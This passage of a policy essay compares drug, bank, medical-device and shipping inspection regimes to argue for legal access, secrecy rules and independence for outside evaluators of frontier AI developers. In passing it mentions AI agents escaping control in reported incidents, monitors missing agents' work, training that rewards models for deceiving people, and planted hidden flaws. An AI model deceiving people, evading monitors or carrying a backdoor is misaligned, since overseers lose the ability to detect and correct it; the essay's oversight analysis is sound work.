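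Refusing entry is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison for a first offence and up to three years for a second offence or one committed with intent to defraud or mislead. But prosecutions are slow, and many of America's drugs and their ingredients are made abroad, where American prosecutors can do little about a manager who refuses entry.

In 2012 Congress added a rule that works faster. The law now treats a drug as adulterated if the owner or operator of the factory "delays, denies, or limits" an inspection. Suppose the managers of a tablet factory in India leave an inspector in a conference room for a day without the records she asked for. The FDA's guidance gives similar behaviour as an example of delaying an inspection. The agency can then stop the tablets at the American border, and ask a court to let it seize any already in the country, even if it has found nothing wrong with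 them.

This rule may be the most useful part of drug law for AI. A law could bar the sale of a model if its developer kept an inspector waiting or withheld a log, and a regulator could easily tell whether either had happened, even without an agreed safety standard. To cover models that a developer uses only internally, the law would have to restrict their use as well as their sale.

### When inspectors need a warrant

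The US Constitution limits the access Congress can grant inspectors. In 1975 a workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, a small electrical and plumbing company in Pocatello, Idaho. He told the owner that no one had complained and that the company had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner refused to let him in without a warrant, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one.

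The court made these warrants easy to get. An agency can get one by showing that it chose the company under a neutral plan, even without evidence that the company has broken the law. The court also left an exception to the warrant requirement for industries with a long history of close regulation, such as alcohol and firearms.

Frontier AI has no such history, so inspectors who wanted to enter a developer's offices against its wishes would probably need a warrant. A public regulator with a sensible plan for choosing which developers to inspect would have little trouble getting one. METR and Apollo could not ask for one, because they are private organisations.

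### Lying to an inspector

Access is of limited use if staff can mislead inspectors without punishment. Federal law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct a government examination of a bank, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. A separate law sets the same maximum for obstructing a federal auditor with intent to deceive or defraud the government. That law covers audits of organisations that receive more than $100,000 a year in federal contracts or grants.

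The second law could apply to an AI developer with a large government contract. It also protects contractors who audit for the government, so it might protect METR's staff if the government hired them to do so. When METR works by agreement with a developer, a developer's employee who misleads METR may break the agreement or a company rule, but the obstruction laws for audits and bank examinations do not apply.

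### The dispute over Chinese auditors

Even a clear legal right to inspect may not secure access abroad. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act lets the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. China kept PCAOB inspectors out for years, citing national sovereignty and state secrets.

American officials first tried to punish the auditors. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting firms for withholding their working papers. A judge ordered a six-month suspension for four of them. In 2015 those four settled for $500,000 each instead, but the PCAOB still couldn't inspect them.

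In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that its staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required regulators to ban trading of a company's shares in the United States if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk.

China signed an agreement in August 2022 that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, read the working papers without redactions and interview staff. The PCAOB sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks, and in December it announced that it had received complete access for the first time. Its inspectors had reviewed eight audits by two firms and found serious faults in seven.

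Inspections continued in the following years, and the threat remains. Congress has shortened the period from three years to two, and the PCAOB can declare at any time that China is blocking it again. China's cooperation therefore depends on how much its companies want American investors.

The 2020 law worked where the case against the auditors had failed, because it threatened something China valued. But it also led five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, to announce two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI developer with a lot to hide might similarly withdraw from a country that insisted on inspection, though few could realistically leave the United States or the European Union.

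### AI law in December 2026

The European Union has the clearest powers over frontier developers. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. In a formal request, the Commission must state the legal basis, the purpose, a deadline and the fines for supplying wrong or misleading information. Under Article 92, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating the most serious risks. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

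Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request for information or refusing access for an evaluation. It has been able to enforce binding requests only since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. If it appointed Apollo, for example, OpenAI could not choose which of Apollo's questions to answer. But none of the three articles lets anyone enter an office or question staff under oath. The act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market, so it may not apply to a model that only employees use.

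American law gives outsiders much less. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act. The developer still picks the auditor, and the audit's usefulness will depend on what the auditor can see.

California came close to a similar rule in 2025. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from the state's main frontier AI law, SB 53, to satisfy its opponents. In September 2026 the state passed two narrower laws. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) explains that under SB 813, officials must certify independent verification organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's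 *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes these as standards for audits under other state laws. The two laws help establish who is fit to inspect a developer, but another law would have to require the developer to give them access.

In November, California officials and four outside experts recommended a law requiring independent testing of AI models throughout training, development and use, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Verifiers would get "sufficient access" to models and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

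If "sufficient" meant only API access, evaluators would gain little that they cannot already negotiate. The report isn't binding, and legislators could not introduce bills based on it until 7 December.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have the government license verification organisations and authorise them to test whether developers met safety criteria. The White House accord, which six companies signed in September, is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but an evaluator who was refused access could not enforce it.

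| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Does it give an outsider a right to see anything? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Yes. The Commission and experts it appoints can demand documents and access to models |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Only indirectly. The developer must hire an auditor each year |
| California SB 813 | Signed; certification due by January 2028 | No |
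| California AB 1405 | Signed | No |
| California's November report | Recommendations only | Not yet. It would give verifiers access to models |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Not yet |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No |

An ordinary lawsuit may give the state access to more of OpenAI's records than any of these American measures. California's attorney general sued the company in November over attacks by its agents, and ITPro reports that he counted 80 incidents involving a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand documents and question employees under oath. But they can do so only because the attacks have already happened, and only about matters in the case.

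### Staff who talk to inspectors

A right to interview employees is of little use if they expect to lose their jobs for answering. American nuclear plants may not punish workers for reporting safety problems to their employer or to the NRC. A worker fired for this can complain to the Department of Labor, and must show that the report contributed to the firing. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the worker anyway. The worker can win back the job and the lost pay, and the NRC can separately fine the plant.

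Banking law has a similar rule for employees who give information to a federal banking regulator or the attorney general. The information can be about a possible breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety. Employees of a bank can sue in federal court within two years.

AI developers' staff have weaker protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. SB 53 protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed its coverage mainly to employees whose job is to deal with safety risks.

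### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026 shows why the difference matters. During an investigation into a leak about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, the company's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

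OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company said in a statement that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It gave few details in public, saying it generally keeps such matters private.

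The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt.

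OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company is entitled to fire people who leak its secrets, and it may have decent reasons for not publishing the evidence. But if a nuclear plant fired three safety engineers soon after they had helped an NRC investigation, and they complained, the plant would have to show evidence to an official who could order it to take them back.

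In a letter dated 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared and with whom, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The members were in the minority party and could not issue a subpoena on their own, so OpenAI could choose how fully to answer.

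Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals seem to have frightened other staff. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He wants developers to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. Such rules would help honest employees avoid mistakes, though a company could also write them to keep people quiet.

A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and contractors, including those who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in November. California's experts want to extend the state's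 protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

These proposals would still leave a gap, because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report to the government or to their own managers. Korbak and Balesni were talking to private evaluators. If governments rely on such evaluators, they should protect an engineer who answers METR's questions as well as they protect one who answers a regulator's.

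## Can inspectors keep what they learn secret?

Engineers who talk freely to an evaluator will eventually mention something valuable to a rival. Developers cite the risk of leaks as a reason to limit access, while evaluators worry that developers will use secrecy to hide bad findings. Other industries have faced both problems, and bank regulators have gone furthest towards secrecy.

### What a bank may not reveal about itself

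An American bank may not tell the public what its examiners think of it. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) define confidential supervisory information as nonpublic information that the Fed's staff create or obtain in supervising or investigating a bank, along with anything derived from it. This includes examination reports, letters to the bank and investigators' requests for documents. If a manager quotes an examiner's criticism in an internal memo, that part of the memo is confidential too.

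The information belongs to the Federal Reserve, even when the bank has it. Where its business requires, the bank can share it with its directors, staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors, and with contractors who agree in writing to protect it. The bank needs the Federal Reserve's permission to tell almost anyone else. So a bank can't advertise a good rating, or publish its examiners' letter to dispute what it thinks is a mistake.

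Regulators have two main reasons for this. The first, given in OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), is that banks and examiners need confidentiality to exchange information candidly. Managers don't want the weaknesses they admit to examiners made public. The second is the fear of bank runs. If banks with good ratings could publish them, depositors would suspect that the banks that stayed silent had bad ones, so the ban has to cover good news as well as bad.

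A bank's own business records do not become confidential just because examiners copied them. An AI law should include the same exception to confidentiality, or a developer could hide an embarrassing incident log by giving it to an evaluator.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records, but it exempts records about the examination or condition of banks. A separate exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that any company gives to an agency.

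People who sue a bank face a further obstacle, the bank examination privilege, which lets a regulator withhold its opinions and recommendations from a court case. The privilege belongs to the regulator, so the bank can't waive it. It doesn't cover plain facts, and a judge can override it for a good enough reason.

Suppose shareholders sue the directors of a failed bank for lending too much to one property company. They can demand the bank's loan records, but to get the letter in which examiners warned the directors about those loans, they must first show the Federal Reserve a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality. If the Federal Reserve refuses, they can ask the judge for the letter. The judge will consider how much it matters to the case, whether the shareholders could get the same evidence elsewhere, and whether disclosure would make examiners more timid in future.

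### Inspectors who can go to prison

Three American laws make it a crime for inspectors to reveal what they learn. The Trade Secrets Act (Title 18 of the United States Code, section 1905) applies to federal employees in general. Besides trade secrets, it covers other confidential business information, such as a company's processes, profits and losses. An employee who discloses it without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job.

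The next section of the code, 1906, sets the same maximum sentence for bank examiners who reveal, without permission, the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans. It applies to any examiner, "public or private", so Congress has already made secrecy a criminal duty for some inspectors who do not work for the government.

Drug law forbids anyone to reveal a trade secret about a manufacturing method learned in an FDA inspection, or to use it for their own advantage. The maximum sentence is one year in prison for a first offence and three years for a repeat offence or one committed with intent to defraud. The law allows disclosure to the FDA's parent department, Congress, or a court hearing a case under the drug laws.

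In August 2026 the OCC proposed removing a reference to criminal penalties from its disclosure rules, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*. An agency can't repeal a statute, so the criminal offences would remain.

### Leaks that came to light

Some inspectors and other regulatory staff have broken these duties. In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed confidential documents about banks to a former colleague who had joined Goldman Sachs. Both men pleaded guilty to theft of government property and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's banking regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. In 2012 a court sentenced an FDA chemist to five years in prison for trading shares on advance knowledge of drug approvals. The trades had earned him more than $3.7 million.

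Governments can also misuse inspections. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. If a Chinese developer were asked to admit American inspectors, it would probably bring this up.

Hackers may be a bigger danger than dishonest staff. In late 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online. In 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had gained access to highly sensitive information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026). Bloomberg reported that they had been reading the emails of about 100 officials for more than a year. It also reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY, two of the largest American banks, then limited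 what they sent the OCC electronically.

A few famous cases are too little evidence to estimate how often examiners leak. Undetected leaks never reach a court, so the rarity of convictions doesn't show that criminal penalties work well. The cases do suggest that regulators should worry about the security of their computers at least as much as about their employees' honesty, because a single intruder can read the files of many honest employees.

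### Locked rooms and borrowed computers

The safest way to keep hackers from stealing a document from a regulator is not to give the regulator a copy. SIFMA, a trade group for the securities industry, complains in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that once data leaves a firm, the firm can learn little about who copies it or how they store it.

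American bank regulators partly accepted this argument in July 2026. The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets banks identify documents they consider highly sensitive, such as network diagrams and the detailed results of simulated cyberattacks. Examiners may then read these at the bank or on its systems, or accept a summary. Examiners decide whether a document is that sensitive, and can still take a copy if they need one for their records. The agencies also promised to tell affected banks of a serious breach within 72 hours of establishing that it had probably happened and whom it affected.

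Other fields use similar controls, several of which Charnock and colleagues describe. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must give the inspectors secure offices, with workstations in a room they can lock. The inspectors get read-only access to the relevant systems, so they can search the records without altering them. Outside experts on the team each sign a confidentiality agreement.

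In American patent cases, one software company often has to show another its source code. Under the model order of the federal court in northern California, the other side's experts read the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, usually at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They can't copy the files, but they can ask for printouts of short passages they need for the case. Their side must record everyone who inspects the code. People who have seen the code also may not help write patents on the same subject for two years, because they can't be expected to forget what they read.

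Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", which may be physical or digital. Suppose two supermarket chains want to know how much they would save by buying together. Competition law stops them from showing each other what they pay suppliers before the deal closes. They can instead send both price lists to a small outside team. The team compares the lists in the clean room and reports only the likely total saving, so neither chain has seen the other's prices if the merger falls through.

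AI evaluators could use a clean room to compare incident records from several developers. They could report that three companies' monitors had failed in the same way, for example, without telling any of them how the others' monitors worked.

These controls work better for files than for conversations. Charnock and colleagues point out that people working inside a developer may overhear things outside their remit, or pick up how its engineers approach a problem. Evaluators take that knowledge with them when they leave. A waiting period before they can join a competitor would help, and Charnock and colleagues add that, with strict enough rules, evaluators might be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be able to move straight to a rival. This is a good point, but California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs, so a waiting period for evaluators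 there might need a statute like the one for senior bank examiners.

### What secrecy costs

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors and investors did not know that it had 31 open supervisory findings. Outsiders could not tell that its examiners were acting too slowly until the Federal Reserve published its review after the bank failed. When a bank survives, the public usually never learns whether examiners caught a serious problem or missed one. Researchers, journalists and voters therefore judge bank supervision largely by its failures, which is unfair to good examiners and lets weak ones go unnoticed for years.

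Some officials now think the secrecy goes too far. According to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in January 2026 that overly broad secrecy can stop banks from coordinating and sharing risks in ways that would make the system safer. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, have since proposed letting banks share supervisory information with merger partners and others without asking first. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), the OCC would also lift the special secrecy from some information after 25 years. That would help historians, but these changes would do little to help people decide where to keep their savings.

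Other regulators publish far more. The NRC puts most of its inspection reports on nuclear plants online and withholds details that could help an attacker. The FDA publishes warning letters to drug companies and releases many of its inspectors' findings, with trade secrets blacked out. These companies still have to admit inspectors and answer their questions, so regulators can evidently publish a lot without losing access, at least when the law guarantees it.

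Redaction can also make a published report much less useful. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the FDA often blacks out drug names in its factory inspection reports. A patient can then learn that inspectors found a factory dirty, but not whether that factory made their tablets.

### What changes when the evaluator is private

Staff at METR and Apollo are not federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act does not cover their work for a developer. The two organisations usually promise secrecy in a non-disclosure agreement, and the developer can sue if they break it. Under ordinary criminal law, anyone who steals a trade secret for somebody else's commercial benefit can still be imprisoned for up to ten years. But an evaluator who was merely careless, or who published a secret to warn the public, would probably not be guilty of that offence.

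A private evaluator also lacks the examiner's protection in court. After hackers stole customers' data from Capital One, a federal judge ordered the bank to give the people suing it a security consultant's report on the breach. Charnock and colleagues cite the case to warn that a court could order an AI evaluation disclosed too. They fear that a company would create evidence against itself by volunteering for scrutiny, and could avoid doing so by refusing.

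| | OCC bank examiner | FDA inspector | Private AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces secrecy? | Criminal law, with up to a year in prison and loss of the job | Criminal law, with up to a year in prison, or three for a repeat offence | Mainly a contract, which the developer can sue over |
| Can people suing the company get the findings? | The examiner's opinions only if the OCC agrees or a judge overrides it | Often, with trade secrets removed or protected | Often, unless a judge protects them |
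| Does the public see the findings? | Generally not, apart from formal orders | Many of them, with redactions | Only as the agreement allows |

A law could fill both gaps. It could make accredited evaluators criminally liable for revealing trade secrets, as section 1906 does for private bank examiners, and protect their private exchanges with developers from disclosure in lawsuits. That protection should be as narrow as the bank examination privilege, covering opinions but not facts. The law should also leave evaluators free to publish their conclusions, because AI developers have no depositors who might panic.

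Until there is such a law, evaluators depend on good security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, compares the risks of different kinds of access. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove the model's safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. Permission to read the weights creates a high risk of theft. Sending prompts and reading test results are the least risky overall, although enough answers from a model can help a competitor imitate it.

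Hurel and colleagues recommend matching security controls to the level of access. A developer could require an evaluator to pass a security check first, and could log each session and issue passwords that expire when the work ends. The evaluator would have to report any breach. A well-run evaluator could comply with these ordinary precautions, though a small nonprofit might need funding to do so.

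The study is less useful as evidence that evaluators leak. It says that some of the threats are hypothetical and that its examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations. Google supported the project and has an interest in the subject, although the study argues for secure access and against blanket restrictions. The closest example is Meta's LLaMA model. In 2023 Meta let approved outside researchers download it, and the whole model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Embedded evaluators who work on the developer's computers would not need to download anything.

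### Who decides what to black out

Charnock and colleagues propose a rule that would let a developer redact secrets but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would say whether the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

Suppose evaluators find that a developer's monitors missed 40% of its agents' work because of a setting in a particular file. The developer could fairly remove the file name and the setting from the report, at least until it had fixed the fault, but not the 40% figure, which would help readers judge the company and be of little use to a thief.

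Some cases will be harder because a fact can be both secret and embarrassing. For example, if a developer's training method rewarded its models for deceiving people, a full description of the fault might reveal how the method works. The evaluator could describe the fault in general terms, but the evaluator and the developer may disagree about how much detail to include.

A company can ask the FDA to withhold information and explain why, but the agency decides, and either the company or the person who requested the records can challenge the decision in court. AI evaluators have no neutral body like the FDA to rule on redactions, such as those OpenAI can request in Transluce's report. An outside arbitrator who could read the full report but had to keep it secret would be a reasonable substitute for a regulator.

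A developer could also get around the redaction rule by ending the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish anything. Such a clause might persuade a hesitant company to sign up, but it would also let the company suppress the whole report, which is much worse than redacting a paragraph. If developers insist on exit clauses, evaluators should at least keep the right to announce when a developer uses one.

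## Can inspectors paid by the inspected company be trusted?

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep the developer happy, whatever its contract says about publication. Boeing's authorised engineers had a stronger conflict of interest because Boeing employed them. An outside firm's evaluators don't work for the developer, but the developer still pays their firm.

Private firms inspect medical devices in Europe and merchant ships worldwide. The law requires the inspected companies to let these firms in, and the companies pay for the inspections.

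### Notified bodies

A manufacturer cannot legally sell a new pacemaker in the EU until a notified body, which the manufacturer hires, has certified it. A notified body is usually a private organisation that an EU state has designated to certify products of that kind. No European agency approves the pacemaker in the way the FDA approves a drug.

Before a state designates a notified body, officials examine the body's staff, procedures and finances, with help from the European Commission and experts from other states. National officials check it again every year. A manufacturer can choose any designated body in the EU that covers its type of device.

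Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a manufacturer must allow every audit its inspector, called a notified body, needs and supply all the relevant information. The notified body reads the technical file, which covers the design, the materials, the test results and the evidence from patients. It audits the factory's quality system before it issues a certificate and at least once a year afterwards. At least once every five years it must also arrive unannounced and test a sample of the products. If the manufacturer refuses, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

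Notified bodies compete for customers, and a manufacturer that dislikes a strict one can look for another. In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant whose design resembled implants already withdrawn as dangerous, and found a notified body willing to certify it. The regulation now bars a manufacturer from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment and requires it to disclose earlier applications.

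### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. From 1997 its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection firm. PIP stated in its file that it filled the implants with an approved medical silicone, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

European law at the time required TÜV Rheinland to assess PIP's quality system and design file, then inspect the factory periodically to check that PIP was following the approved system. The law allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and the related paperwork. In those ten years the inspectors never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested.

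French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, at least 300,000 women in dozens of countries had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

PIP had gone bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had paid for an operation to remove her implants, claimed €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that the company was not buying the approved silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's highest civil court then dismissed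 her claim. Three years later, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body could in principle owe compensation to patients.

A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, and France's highest court ordered a new hearing in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found the firm negligent but rejected the claims of some women who had received their implants earlier.

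Nobody proved that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud or ignored it to keep a customer, and the firm maintained that PIP had deceived it too. The payment probably weakened inspections less directly. The law required little, and notified bodies had no commercial reason to do more. One that demanded invoices and made unannounced visits would have cost more and annoyed its customers, who could get the same certificate from a competitor with less trouble.

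In 2013 the European Commission responded by recommending surprise visits and telling notified bodies to compare the amount of raw material a factory had bought with the number of products it had made. That was close to the check Schmitt had said would expose PIP. The 2017 regulation made surprise visits and sample tests compulsory. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

### Classification societies

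In the eighteenth century, London insurers set up a register that graded ships by how sound they were. It became Lloyd's Register, now one of about a dozen large classification societies, private organisations that survey and certify ships. The shipowner pays for the surveys, though insurers, lenders and cargo owners also rely on them.

A classification society approves a ship's drawings and watches the yard build it. Its surveyors return every year, and every five years they do a more thorough survey, measuring how much corrosion has thinned the steel. If they find a weak plate, they give the owner a deadline to replace it. An owner who misses the deadline or refuses a survey can lose the ship's "class". The ship then generally loses its insurance, and few ports or customers will accept it.

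Many flag states (the countries where owners register their ships) also authorise classification societies to carry out the safety surveys that international treaties require. A society needs the European Commission's recognition to do this for an EU country. The Commission reassesses each recognised society at least every two years, and can fine it up to 5% of its relevant turnover or withdraw recognition.

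The EU first seriously tightened these rules after the loss of the *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker. On 12 December 1999 the ship broke in two off Brittany, and about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil polluted some 400 kilometres of coast. Its steel was badly corroded. The Italian classification society RINA had begun classing the ship in 1998 and had renewed its class. A few weeks before the sinking, a RINA surveyor noticed corrosion in the tanks but put off a closer inspection until January.

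In 2008 a Paris court convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total, the ship's owner and its manager. It fined RINA €375,000 and made the four share damages of about €192 million. The judges thought RINA had renewed the certificate without a proper survey. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from prosecution because it had certified the ship on Malta's behalf. France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

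Such judgments are rare. The tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002 and did even more damage. Spain sued the ship's classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, in New York, and lost in 2012 because it could not show that the society had been reckless. In both the *Erika* and PIP cases, the courts took more than ten years to settle who was liable. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a weak substitute for checking inspectors while they work.

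### The experiment in Gujarat

Scandals reveal little about how often paid inspectors mislead people, because honest inspections rarely make the news. Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment and published the results in 2013. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the existing one. Under the reform, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave some profit. Other technicians then repeated the measurements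 at a random sample of the factories (the "back-checks"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched suspiciously just below the legal limit, and 29% of audits of dust and soot from chimneys wrongly reported that a factory was within the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so it is hard to blame the false reports on incompetence.

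The factories also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the normal spread between factories, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. This estimate is much less precise than the one for false reports. The cuts also depended on the power of Gujarat's regulator to shut factories or cut off their water and electricity, so honest reports to a regulator without such powers might have changed nothing.

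The experiment cannot show which part of the reform worked, because random assignment, central payment, a better fee and back-checks all began together. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but its effect is hard to isolate because auditors had spent that year getting used to the other changes. Back-checks alone might have been enough, since an auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a reason to be honest whoever pays. But they might have done little if factories could still drop auditors who reported bad news.

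Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands, and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory was paying. Payment was not assigned at random, so the factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that who pays the auditor matters even without other changes to the audit system.

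The central fund would be easier to copy for AI than the back-checks. A chimney's emissions change little from week to week, so an inspector can measure them again, but an AI developer may have replaced the model or the monitor before anyone returns. A second evaluator could rerun some tests on the same checkpoint if the developer had to keep it available.

### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that developers should not own, govern or have "other significant commercial business" with the organisations that evaluate them, and that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on what they find. It also says that evaluators should have enough protection from retaliation, including secure funding, to publish unflattering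 conclusions. Its other conditions cover access, openness about methods, and the use of several evaluators with different expertise.

Evaluators could still accept ordinary fees from a developer under the letter's terms. PIP's payments to TÜV Rheinland would probably have met the condition on payment, because a notified body charges for its work whether or not it grants the certificate. The condition rules out bribes, but it leaves the evaluator hoping for a new contract next year, so the demand for secure funding may turn out to be more important.

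### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on the same day. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. This includes attacking models to find faults, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly.

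Anthropic and Accenture were already partners. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint group with Accenture to sell AI systems built on Claude to large companies. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and Accenture's developers became the largest group of users of Anthropic's programming tool. The two firms also planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was dangerous, they would damage a product their colleagues sell.

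Financial auditing has faced this problem. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen, its auditor, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit. An accounting firm with a business group like Accenture's could not audit Anthropic's accounts if Anthropic were listed in the United States.

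Accenture also has ties to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) mentions a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier. The Anthropic arrangement isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. Good relations with every developer might stop Accenture from favouring one, but they would also give it a reason to go easy on all of them.

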